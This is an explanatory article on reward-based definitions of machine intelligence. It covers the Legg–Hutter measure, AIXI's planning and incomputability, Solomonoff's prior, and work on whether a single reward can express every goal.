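# Reward-based definitions of machine intelligence and what they say about the limits of future AI

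## Agents, rewards and program length

A reward-based definition of machine intelligence is a mathematical measure of the reward that an agent, such as a computer program, would earn across many different environments. The best known is universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and it gives simpler environments more weight. It has a proven maximum, which is reached by AIXI, an agent that Hutter had described some years earlier and that no computer can run.

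Few definitions of intelligence have a maximum score, and one that does raises the question of whether that maximum limits what future AI systems could do. Answering this requires concepts from two fields. The agents and environments come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. The weights come from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

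### The definition in words

Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They defend it as a summary of what others have said about intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) list 71 definitions, including their own. Of these, 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They identify the recurring features: intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their definition combines these features. It doesn't mention learning or understanding because Legg and Hutter consider them implicit, as the abilities that enable an agent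 to succeed in many environments.

The sentence is older than the published list, though. It appears in Legg and Hutter's *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), with "general ability" where later versions have "ability". *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) supports it with six quotations, and *Universal Intelligence* uses ten. Legg and Hutter chose those ten because they take a similar view, which partly explains why the quoted experts agree.

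Some of the 71 definitions fit poorly. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon counted knowledge already possessed as part of intelligence, and Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter reply that intelligence is the effect of such abilities, and that a machine might produce the same effect with abilities humans lack.

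Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out the time and computation an agent needs, and this omission has the largest consequences. Ray Kurzweil's definition in the collection includes the use of limited resources, including time, and Pei Wang's includes adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large look-up table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it performed well everywhere. Because their definition ignores resources, an agent that no computer can run can have the top score.

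*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the general idea of linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the mathematical version's reliance on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

An agent needs a way to find out what its goal is before anyone can score it. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require language, which a dog or a simple learning program does not have. Legg and Hutter therefore use reward, as animal trainers do. In their definition, reward is a number that the environment sends at each step to indicate how well the agent is doing. The drawback is that the agent must discover the task while trying to solve it, and a poor score does not show whether it failed to discover the task or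 failed to solve it.

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action from a finite list. The cycles continue without end. The agent (written π) is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything seen and done so far. The environment (written μ) is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, also based on the whole history. These definitions don't restrict what is inside the agent or the environment. As Legg and Hutter point out, π could describe a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. Since the environment determines when rewards arrive, it already includes the goal, so specifying an environment is enough to specify a test.

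Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent must guess, before they settle, whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. Two fair coins show no heads with probability 1/4, one head with probability 1/2 and two heads with probability 1/4, which determines the expected reward per round for each guess. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for coins that each land heads 80% of the time.

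| Guess | Expected reward, fair coins | Expected reward, 80% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 1/4 × $1 = $0.25 | $0.04 |
| 1 head | 1/2 × $1 = $0.50 | $0.32 |
| 2 heads | 1/4 × $1 = $0.25 | $0.64 |

With fair coins, the best agent always guesses 1 and has nothing to learn. Once each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 is better. An agent that keeps a tally and switches then earns about $0.64 a round in the biased game, while one that always guesses 1 earns $0.32. When the coins are fair, keeping a tally lowers the agent's earnings only slightly. In this framework, adaptation appears as higher average reward across several environments, even when a fixed rule is unbeatable in one of them.

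### Value, and how to count later rewards

An agent's value in an environment is the total reward it is expected to earn there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The game above never ends, so without scaling, each of the three guesses would have an infinite expected total, and the totals could not rank them.

The other difficulty is timing, because which of two agents is better can depend on how much later rewards count. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), compares two agents. One immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per cycle and sticks to it. The other explores for 90 cycles, averaging 0.1, and then earns 1 in every cycle. The steady agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles, but the explorer leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000.

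The usual answer in reinforcement learning is geometric discounting. Pick a number γ between 0 and 1, multiply the reward in cycle *i* by γ to the power *i*, and divide by the sum of all those factors:

V = expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

This keeps the value between 0 and 1, but it also fixes how far ahead the agent has reason to plan, at roughly 1/(1 − γ) cycles. At γ = 0.95 that is 20 cycles, and a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away is worth about 0.42. In Legg's comparison, the explorer wins only if γ is above about 0.991, a horizon of about 110 cycles. No single value of γ works for a universal measure, because for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter note that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess. They also consider dividing the reward in cycle *i* by *i*², which makes the horizon grow in proportion to the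 agent's age, but settle on something simpler.

What they settle on is a condition on the environments. They admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, and then add the rewards up with no discount at all:

V = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The Two Coins Game qualifies if its prize shrinks, say by starting at 1/2 and halving each round. A perfect guesser would then collect 1 in total. With fair coins, always guessing 1 has a value of 1/2, and always guessing 0 has a value of 1/4.

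This removes γ from the formula, but the choice between early and late reward remains. Legg argues that the admitted environments include every time preference, because some give reward early and others give it late. How much each preference counts then depends on the environments' weights.

An obvious objection is that the universe need not cap an agent's rewards. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe contains no rewards, because reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state and caps the reward, but they include that system in the environment for convenience.

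### Computable environments and shortest programs

Legg and Hutter's definition refers to "a wide range of environments", so they need to specify which environments count. They would like to include every possible environment, but each one is a rule for assigning probabilities, and there are uncountably many such rules and only countably many finite descriptions. Most of the rules therefore have no finite description, and Legg and Hutter include only the computable ones.

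Computable here means computable by a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which follows a finite table of rules while reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. An ordinary computer would be equivalent to a universal Turing machine if it had infinite memory and never broke down. An environment is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities, so a computable environment can involve chance. For example, a very short program can give the probability of heads on each coin flip as 1/2, which is enough to define the environment, even though no program can print a typical endless sequence of flips.

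The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* when run on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine.

A string of a trillion zeros takes up a trillion bits when written out, but a short program can produce it by printing 0 in a loop. The number one trillion takes about 40 bits to write down and the loop needs little more, so K is tiny compared with the string's length. A string of a trillion coin flips almost certainly can't be produced by a much shorter program, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

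The digits of π look patternless, but a very short program can generate them forever. Legg guesses that it would still be at least ten times as long as the one-line program that prints endless 1s.

No program can compute K in general, which seriously limits its practical use. Some short program might output *x* after running for an immense time, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Trying out programs can lower an estimate of K, but usually doesn't show whether the estimate has reached the true value.

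The definition also depends on the reference machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose *p* is the shortest program for *x* on machine U, and somebody prefers machine U′. Because U′ is universal, there is a program *q* that makes it imitate U. Feeding U′ first *q* and then *p* produces *x*, so

K on U′ ≤ K on U + length of *q*

The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that is the same for every *x*. If the translating programs are 1,000 bits long, the difference is negligible for an object with a complexity of a billion bits, but for an object with a complexity of 50 bits the theorem gives almost no information about its complexity on the other machine. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines, but the theorem gives no way to tell which machines are reasonable.

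### Solomonoff's prior

An idea from the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turns complexity into a weighting. He wanted a general method for predicting how likely each continuation of a sequence is, given its start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of data, can do this only with a set of starting probabilities, called a prior. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed deriving the prior from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print the sequence.

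The modern form of the prior uses a universal machine running a program made of random coin flips. The prior probability of a string *x* is the chance that the output begins with *x*. A particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the probability. A 20-bit program has about one chance in a million, and a 30-bit program about one in a billion. All programs that print *x* contribute to its probability, and the short ones contribute most. Legg connects this with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that is consistent with the facts and Occam's preference for the simplest. The predicted probability of a continuation is the prior probability of the string followed by that continuation, divided by the prior probability of the string alone.

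A second construction averages the predictions of all computable probability rules, giving each rule ν the weight 2 to the power of −K(ν). Strictly, the set is somewhat larger, because it also includes rules computable only by approximation from below. A weighting like this, which gives every rule in the class a positive weight, is a universal prior. The average agrees with the coin-flip version up to a constant factor.

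The averaged form makes it easier to see why the method works. Suppose the sequence comes from some computable rule μ. Since μ is on the list, the average always gives the data at least 2 to the power of −K(μ) times the probability that μ gives them. Not knowing μ at the start therefore adds at most K(μ) bits of loss over the whole infinite sequence. Solomonoff used this to prove that the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, added up over the whole sequence, total at most (ln 2)/2 × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ). For a rule of 100 bits, the total is at most 35. A predictor that answered "50%" at every step of a fixed sequence would reach that total in about 140 steps, and its errors would continue to add up indefinitely.

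Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, give the example of a sequence with binary digits of π in the even places and random bits in the odd ones. Solomonoff's predictions approach certainty in the even places and a probability of 1/2 in the odd ones. Gács and Vitányi also accept the criticism that the sources are computable while the predictor is not.

In sequence prediction, using a different reference machine changes the bound by a constant, which becomes unimportant over a long enough sequence because a wrong guess does not change the sequence. This reasoning does not extend to agents, whose early actions can close off later rewards.

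### From Solomonoff to Legg's thesis

Solomonoff had studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he exchanged ideas on induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In 1956 he was one of about ten participants in the Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Gács and Vitányi, he set out the basic ideas in a report of November 1960 and developed them in the two-part paper of 1964. In the abstract of Part I, Solomonoff acknowledges that this exploratory work contains few rigorous results, and he describes four models of induction, one of which he could not show to be equivalent to the rest. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached the same notion of complexity in 1963–64 while studying information and randomness. Gregory Chaitin also reached it independently. The notion came to be named after Kolmogorov, although he credited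 Solomonoff from 1968 onwards. Leonid Levin put the prior into its cleaner form in the 1970s, and Solomonoff published his error bound in 1978.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) extended this work from prediction by an observer to agents that act. Decision theory already specified the best actions for an agent whose environment has known probabilities. Hutter replaced those probabilities with a universal mixture over environments and later called the resulting agent AIXI. The paper also defines an "intelligence order relation", which ranks agents and places AIXI at the top. A book-length treatment followed in 2005.

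Legg was Hutter's doctoral student at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano, Switzerland. They introduced the new measure in a two-page paper in 2005. The longer 2006 version and *Universal Intelligence* (December 2007) developed it as a weighted sum of an agent's values, written Υ. In a companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they complained that few researchers knew of any alternative to the Turing test and its derivatives.

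The order of discovery affects how much AIXI's top score proves. The agent came first, Hutter built the ranking to match its equations, and Υ derives from that ranking. Legg acknowledges this in his 2008 University of Lugano thesis. He writes, in effect, that a measure that puts AIXI first by construction needs a separate argument to justify calling it a measure of intelligence. He bases that argument on psychologists' definitions of intelligence.

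## The Legg–Hutter measure

The Legg–Hutter score Υ of an agent π adds up the agent's values in all admitted environments, after multiplying each value by a weight that depends on the environment's complexity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

E is the class of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on the reference machine.

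Most of the formula corresponds to the informal definition. The agent is π, its "ability to achieve goals" is V, and the "wide range of environments" is E. The goals are built into the environments, which issue the rewards. But the informal definition doesn't mention simplicity, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) needs a separate justification.

### Why simple environments weigh more

The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Edmonds objected that David Wolpert's "No Free Lunch" theorem rules out universal intelligence. Roughly, the theorem is that every search method does equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that Υ is not an even average. The reply works, but it also means that how agents compare depends heavily on the weights.

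Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, which they also see in ordinary intelligence tests. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, because the *k*th number seems to be 2*k*. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Test-setters mark 10 as correct, so they treat preferring the simpler rule as part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter want a score that rewards this preference on average, so they give simple environments more weight.

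Another of their examples shows why the words "on average" matter. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note for a yes and keeping it for a no. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the 13th. A player who isn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern may survive. The measure gives less weight to games that need longer programs, and adding this exception makes the program longer. If the exception takes 10 extra bits, the deadly game has 1/1,024 of the weight of the harmless one, so answering yes still gives the higher score overall.

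An environment can be complex but trivially easy, for example if it has elaborate rules but gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to models of the environment, not to solutions. A hard problem with a short description therefore keeps a large weight.

Legg and Hutter measure program length on a prefix machine, where no complete program is the beginning of another. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1.

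### A case with three environments

If only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The table compares a generalist, which does fairly well in the two simpler environments, with a specialist that is perfect in the most complex one.

| Environment | Weight | Generalist's value | Contribution | Specialist's value | Contribution |
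|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.013 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| Score | | | 0.281 | | 0.069 |

The generalist scores about four times as much. Going from complete failure to perfection in the 5-bit environment adds only 1/32 to an agent's score, and the agent can gain as much by raising its value in the 2-bit environment by 1/8. An agent perfect in all three environments would score 13/32, or about 0.406, because the weights in this example don't add up to 1.

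The calculation does not depend on how much computing either agent did. Legg and Hutter argue that adding resource limits to the definition would be either superfluous or wrong. If limits are unavoidable, every real agent already has them. If someone discovered a far more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Υ does, however, give higher scores to agents that learn from fewer observations, because they start collecting reward sooner.

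### Ranking example agents

To show that Υ orders agents sensibly, Legg and Hutter go through a series of them, from very weak to very strong.

Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. It still gets some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, also gets a very low score. Its value in chess is very high, but chess has a small weight, and they assume that Deep Blue does poorly everywhere else. Its score depends mostly on what a chess program would output when its input is not a chess position, which they don't specify.

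The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. In 90% of cycles it takes the action with the best average for the current observation, and in the rest it acts at random. Legg and Hutter rank it above both the random agent and Deep Blue, because almost every environment has some structure that it can exploit with such a table.

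The simple learner misses patterns in its own actions, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with an alternation environment. The agent can choose up or down and has nothing to observe. In cycle *k*, the environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) if the agent's last action differed from the one before, and no reward otherwise. An agent that always alternates receives 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4 in total, starting in the third cycle, when it first has two past actions to compare. An agent with a longer memory, whose table also covers the last two actions, observations and rewards, can learn to alternate.

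A longer memory doesn't help with delayed rewards, as in their playground-slide environment. Resting at the bottom of the slide in cycle *k* gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides down whichever action it chooses, and sliding in cycle *k* gives a reward of 2^(−k). Resting in cycles *k* and *k* + 1 gives a total of 3/32 × 2^(−k), while climbing and then sliding gives 1/2 × 2^(−k), more than five times as much. Both table-based learners choose their actions by the next reward alone, so they rest, apart from occasional random climbs. The last agent in the series picks the action with the highest estimated total over the next two rewards, so it climbs.

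This ranking is only partly proved. Simple arithmetic shows that, in the two example environments, alternating beats every other strategy and climbing beats resting. The claims about Υ are weaker, because Legg and Hutter rely on phrases such as "in general" and "almost all" instead of adding up the weighted differences over all environments.

The missing sum matters because the simple learner can earn less than the random agent in the alternation environment. Suppose the learner plays up and then down, and earns its first reward. Its table records that reward under down, so it goes on choosing down about 95% of the time and changes its action in only about one cycle in ten. The random agent changes its action in half of all cycles, so it earns several times as much from then on. One exception doesn't refute a claim about almost all environments, but this environment is very simple and therefore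 has a relatively large weight. The agent with the longer memory has more table entries to fill, so it can learn more slowly than the simple learner in environments where only the latest action matters.

Choosing different example agents would not avoid the problem. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and strictly better in one. If two agents act differently at some point, a computable environment can reproduce the history up to that point and then give full reward forever for one agent's choice and none for the other's, while another environment can do the reverse. Any ranking must therefore weigh an agent's gains in some environments against its losses in others, and the result depends on the weights.

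Only the top place in the ranking of agents follows from the mathematics. Legg and Hutter concede that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to establish which scores higher. They leave the position of humans open, and suggest that humans might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

### One environment made from all of them

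Rewriting the score as an agent's expected reward in a single test makes the highest-scoring agent easier to find. The test picks environment μ at random with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and the agent then acts in it without knowing which one it is. If the weights add up to less than 1, the test may pick no environment, in which case the agent earns no reward. This combined environment is called the universal mixture, written ξ.

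An agent's expected reward in the mixture is the sum, over all environments, of the chance of drawing each one times the expected reward there:

V(π, ξ) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) = Υ(π)

Leike derives this from the fact that expected reward is linear in the environment's probabilities. In the three-environment example, the lottery picks the environments with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 and picks nothing with probability 19/32. The generalist's expected reward is 0.281, the same as its score. The score and the lottery must use the same class of environments and the same weights. Hutter's own mixture covers a slightly larger class, the same one as Solomonoff's.

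The identity turns a score over infinitely many tests into performance on one task, in which the agent doesn't know which environment it is in but can find out more by acting. Suppose the first observation is a red light. The 2-bit environment shows a red light with probability 0.1, and the other two show it with probability 0.8. Multiplying each environment's weight by its probability of a red light gives 0.025, 0.1 and 0.025. Before the observation, the three environments had shares of about 62%, 31% and 8%, with the 2-bit environment ahead because it is the simplest. Afterwards the shares are 17%, 67% and 17%, so a single observation was enough to put the second environment ahead.

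Υ is also easier to use than the ranking it came from, the "intelligence order relation" in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). Under that relation, one agent ranks at least as high as another only if its expected reward in the mixture is at least as high after every possible history. Many pairs of agents can't be ranked this way, since each may do better after some histories. Υ compares expected reward only once, before the first action, so it can rank any two agents.

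### How AIXI plans

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward in the universal mixture, so by the identity above it also has the highest Legg–Hutter score. Hutter gives it a lifetime of *m* cycles. Calling an observation and its reward together a percept *e*, and everything that has happened so far a history *h*, the rule is

V(h) = the maximum over actions *a* of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, e)], summed over percepts *e*

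where *r* is the reward in *e*, and V is 0 after the last cycle. In each cycle AIXI does the following:

1. It multiplies the weight of every environment by the probability that the environment gives to the percepts so far, given the actions taken. Environments that rule out what has happened drop out.
2. It lists every sequence of actions and percepts that could follow until cycle *m*, and calculates the probabilities of the percepts from the reweighted mixture.
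3. It works backwards from the last cycle. For each history that could lead there, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then moves back one cycle and finds the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and later value, and continues in this way to the present.
4. It takes the best current action, receives a real percept, and begins again.

Maximising only the next reward would not be enough. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which the only reward comes from winning. An agent that looks one move ahead sees no difference between most moves, and it would play very badly even if the environment also rewarded it for having more pieces.

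The playground slide example shows how the same calculation determines when an agent explores. The agent is unsure whether there is a slide at the top of the ladder and gives it probability *p*. If the reward for resting now counts as 1 unit, resting for two cycles earns 1.5 units. Climbing takes two cycles and earns 8 units if the slide exists and nothing if it doesn't. An agent that plans two cycles ahead therefore climbs if 8*p* is greater than 1.5, which requires *p* to be above about 19%. With an unlimited horizon, the threshold falls to about 15%, because an agent that finds the slide can use it repeatedly. AIXI has no separate rule for curiosity and explores when the later reward it expects exceeds the reward it gives up by exploring.

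The calculation is enormous. With only two actions and two possible percepts, there are about a trillion possible sequences for the next 20 cycles, and the probability of each is a sum over infinitely many environments.

The phrase "the policy with the highest expected reward" also assumes that such a policy exists. Legg and Hutter write the top score as a maximum, but adding up rewards without a discount doesn't guarantee that any policy reaches it. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it in cycle *n* gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/*n*. Waiting another cycle always improves the odds, but an agent that waits forever gets no reward, so this environment has no best policy. It belongs to E because it is computable and its total reward never exceeds 1. Hutter avoids this problem by giving the agent a finite lifetime, and Leike by discounting later rewards. *Value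 Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function, which roughly means one that events in the distant future can change only slightly. Several policies may be equally good, because two actions can have exactly the same expected reward, so AIXI is strictly the name of a family of agents.

### What having the top score does not mean

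AIXI has the highest average across environments, but it isn't the best agent in every environment. Hutter gives an example with two environments and two possible first actions. In one environment, one action leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The other environment reverses them. Any agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must choose wrongly in one of them, and it can never recover. AIXI chooses the action that leads to heaven in the environment with more weight.

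AIXI can fail to behave optimally in the long run even in environments where mistakes are not fatal. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, but this turned out to be false. Leike presents a proof by Laurent Orseau, who calls the cause the "good enough effect". At some point AIXI calculates that further exploration would lose more reward than it can expect to gain, so it stops exploring. If the environment then changes so that an action AIXI has given up becomes the best one, AIXI never finds out. In the environment used in the proof, AIXI's value stays 1/2 below the best possible from some cycle onwards.

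Some agents avoid this fault. One uses Thompson sampling: it picks an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. AIXI still scores at least as high on Υ by definition. Υ counts expected reward from the first cycle onward, so exploration that increases reward too late, or only in environments with little weight, can lower the score. Someone who thinks intelligence means eventually mastering any environment would have reason to rank the Thompson sampling agent above AIXI.

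Leike points out that the lowest score goes to an agent that plans exactly as AIXI does but minimises reward, and that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. The random agent scores somewhere in between. The lowest score is above 0 because the class includes an environment that always gives full reward, and the highest is below 1 because it also includes one that never gives any.

### Why no program can compute the score

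Calculating Υ exactly would require K for every environment, and no program can compute K in general. There are also infinitely many environments, and an agent's value in each depends on an endless interaction. For an agent that a computer can run, a program could run all environment programs in parallel and add their contributions to the total as the rewards come in. The total would rise towards the agent's score (on Hutter's slightly larger class of environments), but no general method could determine how far below the score it still was.

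AIXI is incomputable too, and Leike proved that this holds for every choice of reference machine. The proof is by contradiction. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, a computable environment could use that program to give no reward as long as the agent acts exactly as AIXI would, and full reward forever after the first deviation. In this environment AIXI receives no reward, and the reward it expects from continuing falls towards zero as it learns to predict the results of its own policy. But AIXI gives this environment some positive weight, and no observation ever counts against it, so the expected reward for deviating never falls below a fixed positive amount. Eventually AIXI would expect more reward from deviating and would therefore have to act differently from AIXI, which is impossible.

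The result still allows a limited kind of approximation. Leike shows that for any margin of error, there is a procedure that eventually settles on an action whose value is within that margin of the best. The procedure gives a provisional action at any time, but it doesn't indicate when it has settled.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the Legg–Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, almost two decades after *Universal Intelligence*. It says the main difficulty is that neither the score nor AIXI is computable.

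### Can a definition do without a test?

Legg and Hutter answer that they have proposed a definition of intelligence, and that a definition need not be a practical test. They compare it with Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, under which an infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no significant regularity or, equivalently, if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a number of statistical tests, and a sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern they miss. Defining randomness as passing those tests would be worse, because somebody could then construct a regular sequence that passes, and it would count as random.

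Legg and Hutter describe a program made up of special routines for common IQ questions. It could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by a fixed set of tests, because without a definition that goes beyond the tests, we would have no basis for calling the score misleading.

The comparison is less convincing as a defence of Υ in particular, because the value of Υ depends on the reference machine. Martin-Löf's definition classifies an infinite sequence as random or not, and the answer is the same for every reference machine, since changing the machine shifts program lengths by at most a constant. For Υ, shifts of that size can raise the weights of some environments and lower those of others, which may change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and say that they know of no elegant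 solution.

Even with a fixed machine, a finite set of results may provide little evidence about which agent scores higher. Suppose the three environments in the earlier example belong to the full infinite class, and we know their weights and both agents' values in them exactly. The other environments can have a combined weight of up to 19/32, or about 0.594. The generalist's score could then be anywhere from 0.281 to 0.875, and the specialist's anywhere from 0.069 to 0.663. These ranges overlap, so the specialist could still have the higher score, even though it did far worse in the two simplest environments.

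## Whether one reward number can stand for any goal

The Legg–Hutter score measures success by adding up rewards, so it can cover only goals that a sum of rewards can represent. Many researchers in reinforcement learning assume that every goal can be represented this way. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

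In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories of observations and actions, without mentioning rewards. Because outcomes may depend on chance, the preferences also cover lotteries over histories. They then ask which of these sets of preferences a reward could reproduce.

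### The conditions on preferences

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the goal either ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: if an apple is better than a banana, then a coin flip between an apple and chocolate is better than the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
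- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences meet all four, a utility function can give each history a number so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. We can then turn utility into reward by making each step's reward the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the final utility.

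This reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Most work in reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same extra step in front of two possible futures must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the added step. They prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when all five conditions hold, and then

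u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future)

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that may pick any direction but must always move in it. No Markov reward based on the agent's position makes the four acceptable policies, one for each direction, better than all others.

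A smaller task from the same paper shows why. An agent can take action *a* or *b* in each of two states, and it must choose a different action in each. Suppose it alternates between the states whatever it does. Let a₁ be the total reward from always choosing *a* in state 1, and define b₁, a₂ and b₂ in the same way. The acceptable policies earn a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂, and both totals must equal the highest possible total, M. The four numbers therefore add up to 2M. The unacceptable policies earn a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, which also add up to 2M. Neither total can exceed M, so both must equal M, and the reward makes all four policies equally good.

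The task violates the fifth condition. The better next action is *b* if the first was *a*, and *a* if the first was *b*. Changing the first action therefore reverses the preference, which multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can't do.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that using several reward signals at once removes this limit, because together they can pick out any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra freedom comes from giving up at least one of their conditions.

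These results barely weaken Υ, because Legg and Hutter let the reward depend on the whole history. A computable environment can record the agent's first move and reward it for repeating that move. The four older conditions still apply, however, and some reasonable-looking goals violate them. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximise one quantity while keeping the expected value of another above a limit. For example, a driverless taxi might have to be as fast as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above.

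| Option | Speed | Safety | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −1 | No |
| Slow | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Very careful | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Coin flip: fast or very careful | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin flip: slow or very careful | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Slow driving is better than fast driving, because fast driving breaks the safety rule. But when each is mixed equally with very careful driving, the mixture containing fast driving is better, which violates independence. No environment in Υ can express this goal, because an environment rewards individual histories and the safety rule applies to an average over histories. An environment could penalise each unsafe trip, but that would be a different goal.

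### Goods of incomparable size

Continuity is more controversial. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) argues that some goods differ so much in size that real numbers can't measure them, and concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce artificial general intelligence.

The argument uses the Archimedean property of the real numbers: if you keep adding the same positive amount, however small, the total eventually exceeds any given number. Suppose each outcome in an endless series x₀, x₁, x₂, … is significantly better than the last, and another outcome *y* is significantly better than all of them. If a significant improvement always adds at least some fixed positive amount of reward *r*, then xₙ has at least *n* × *r* more reward than x₀. For a large enough *n*, the reward for xₙ exceeds the reward for *y*, which contradicts the assumption that *y* is better.

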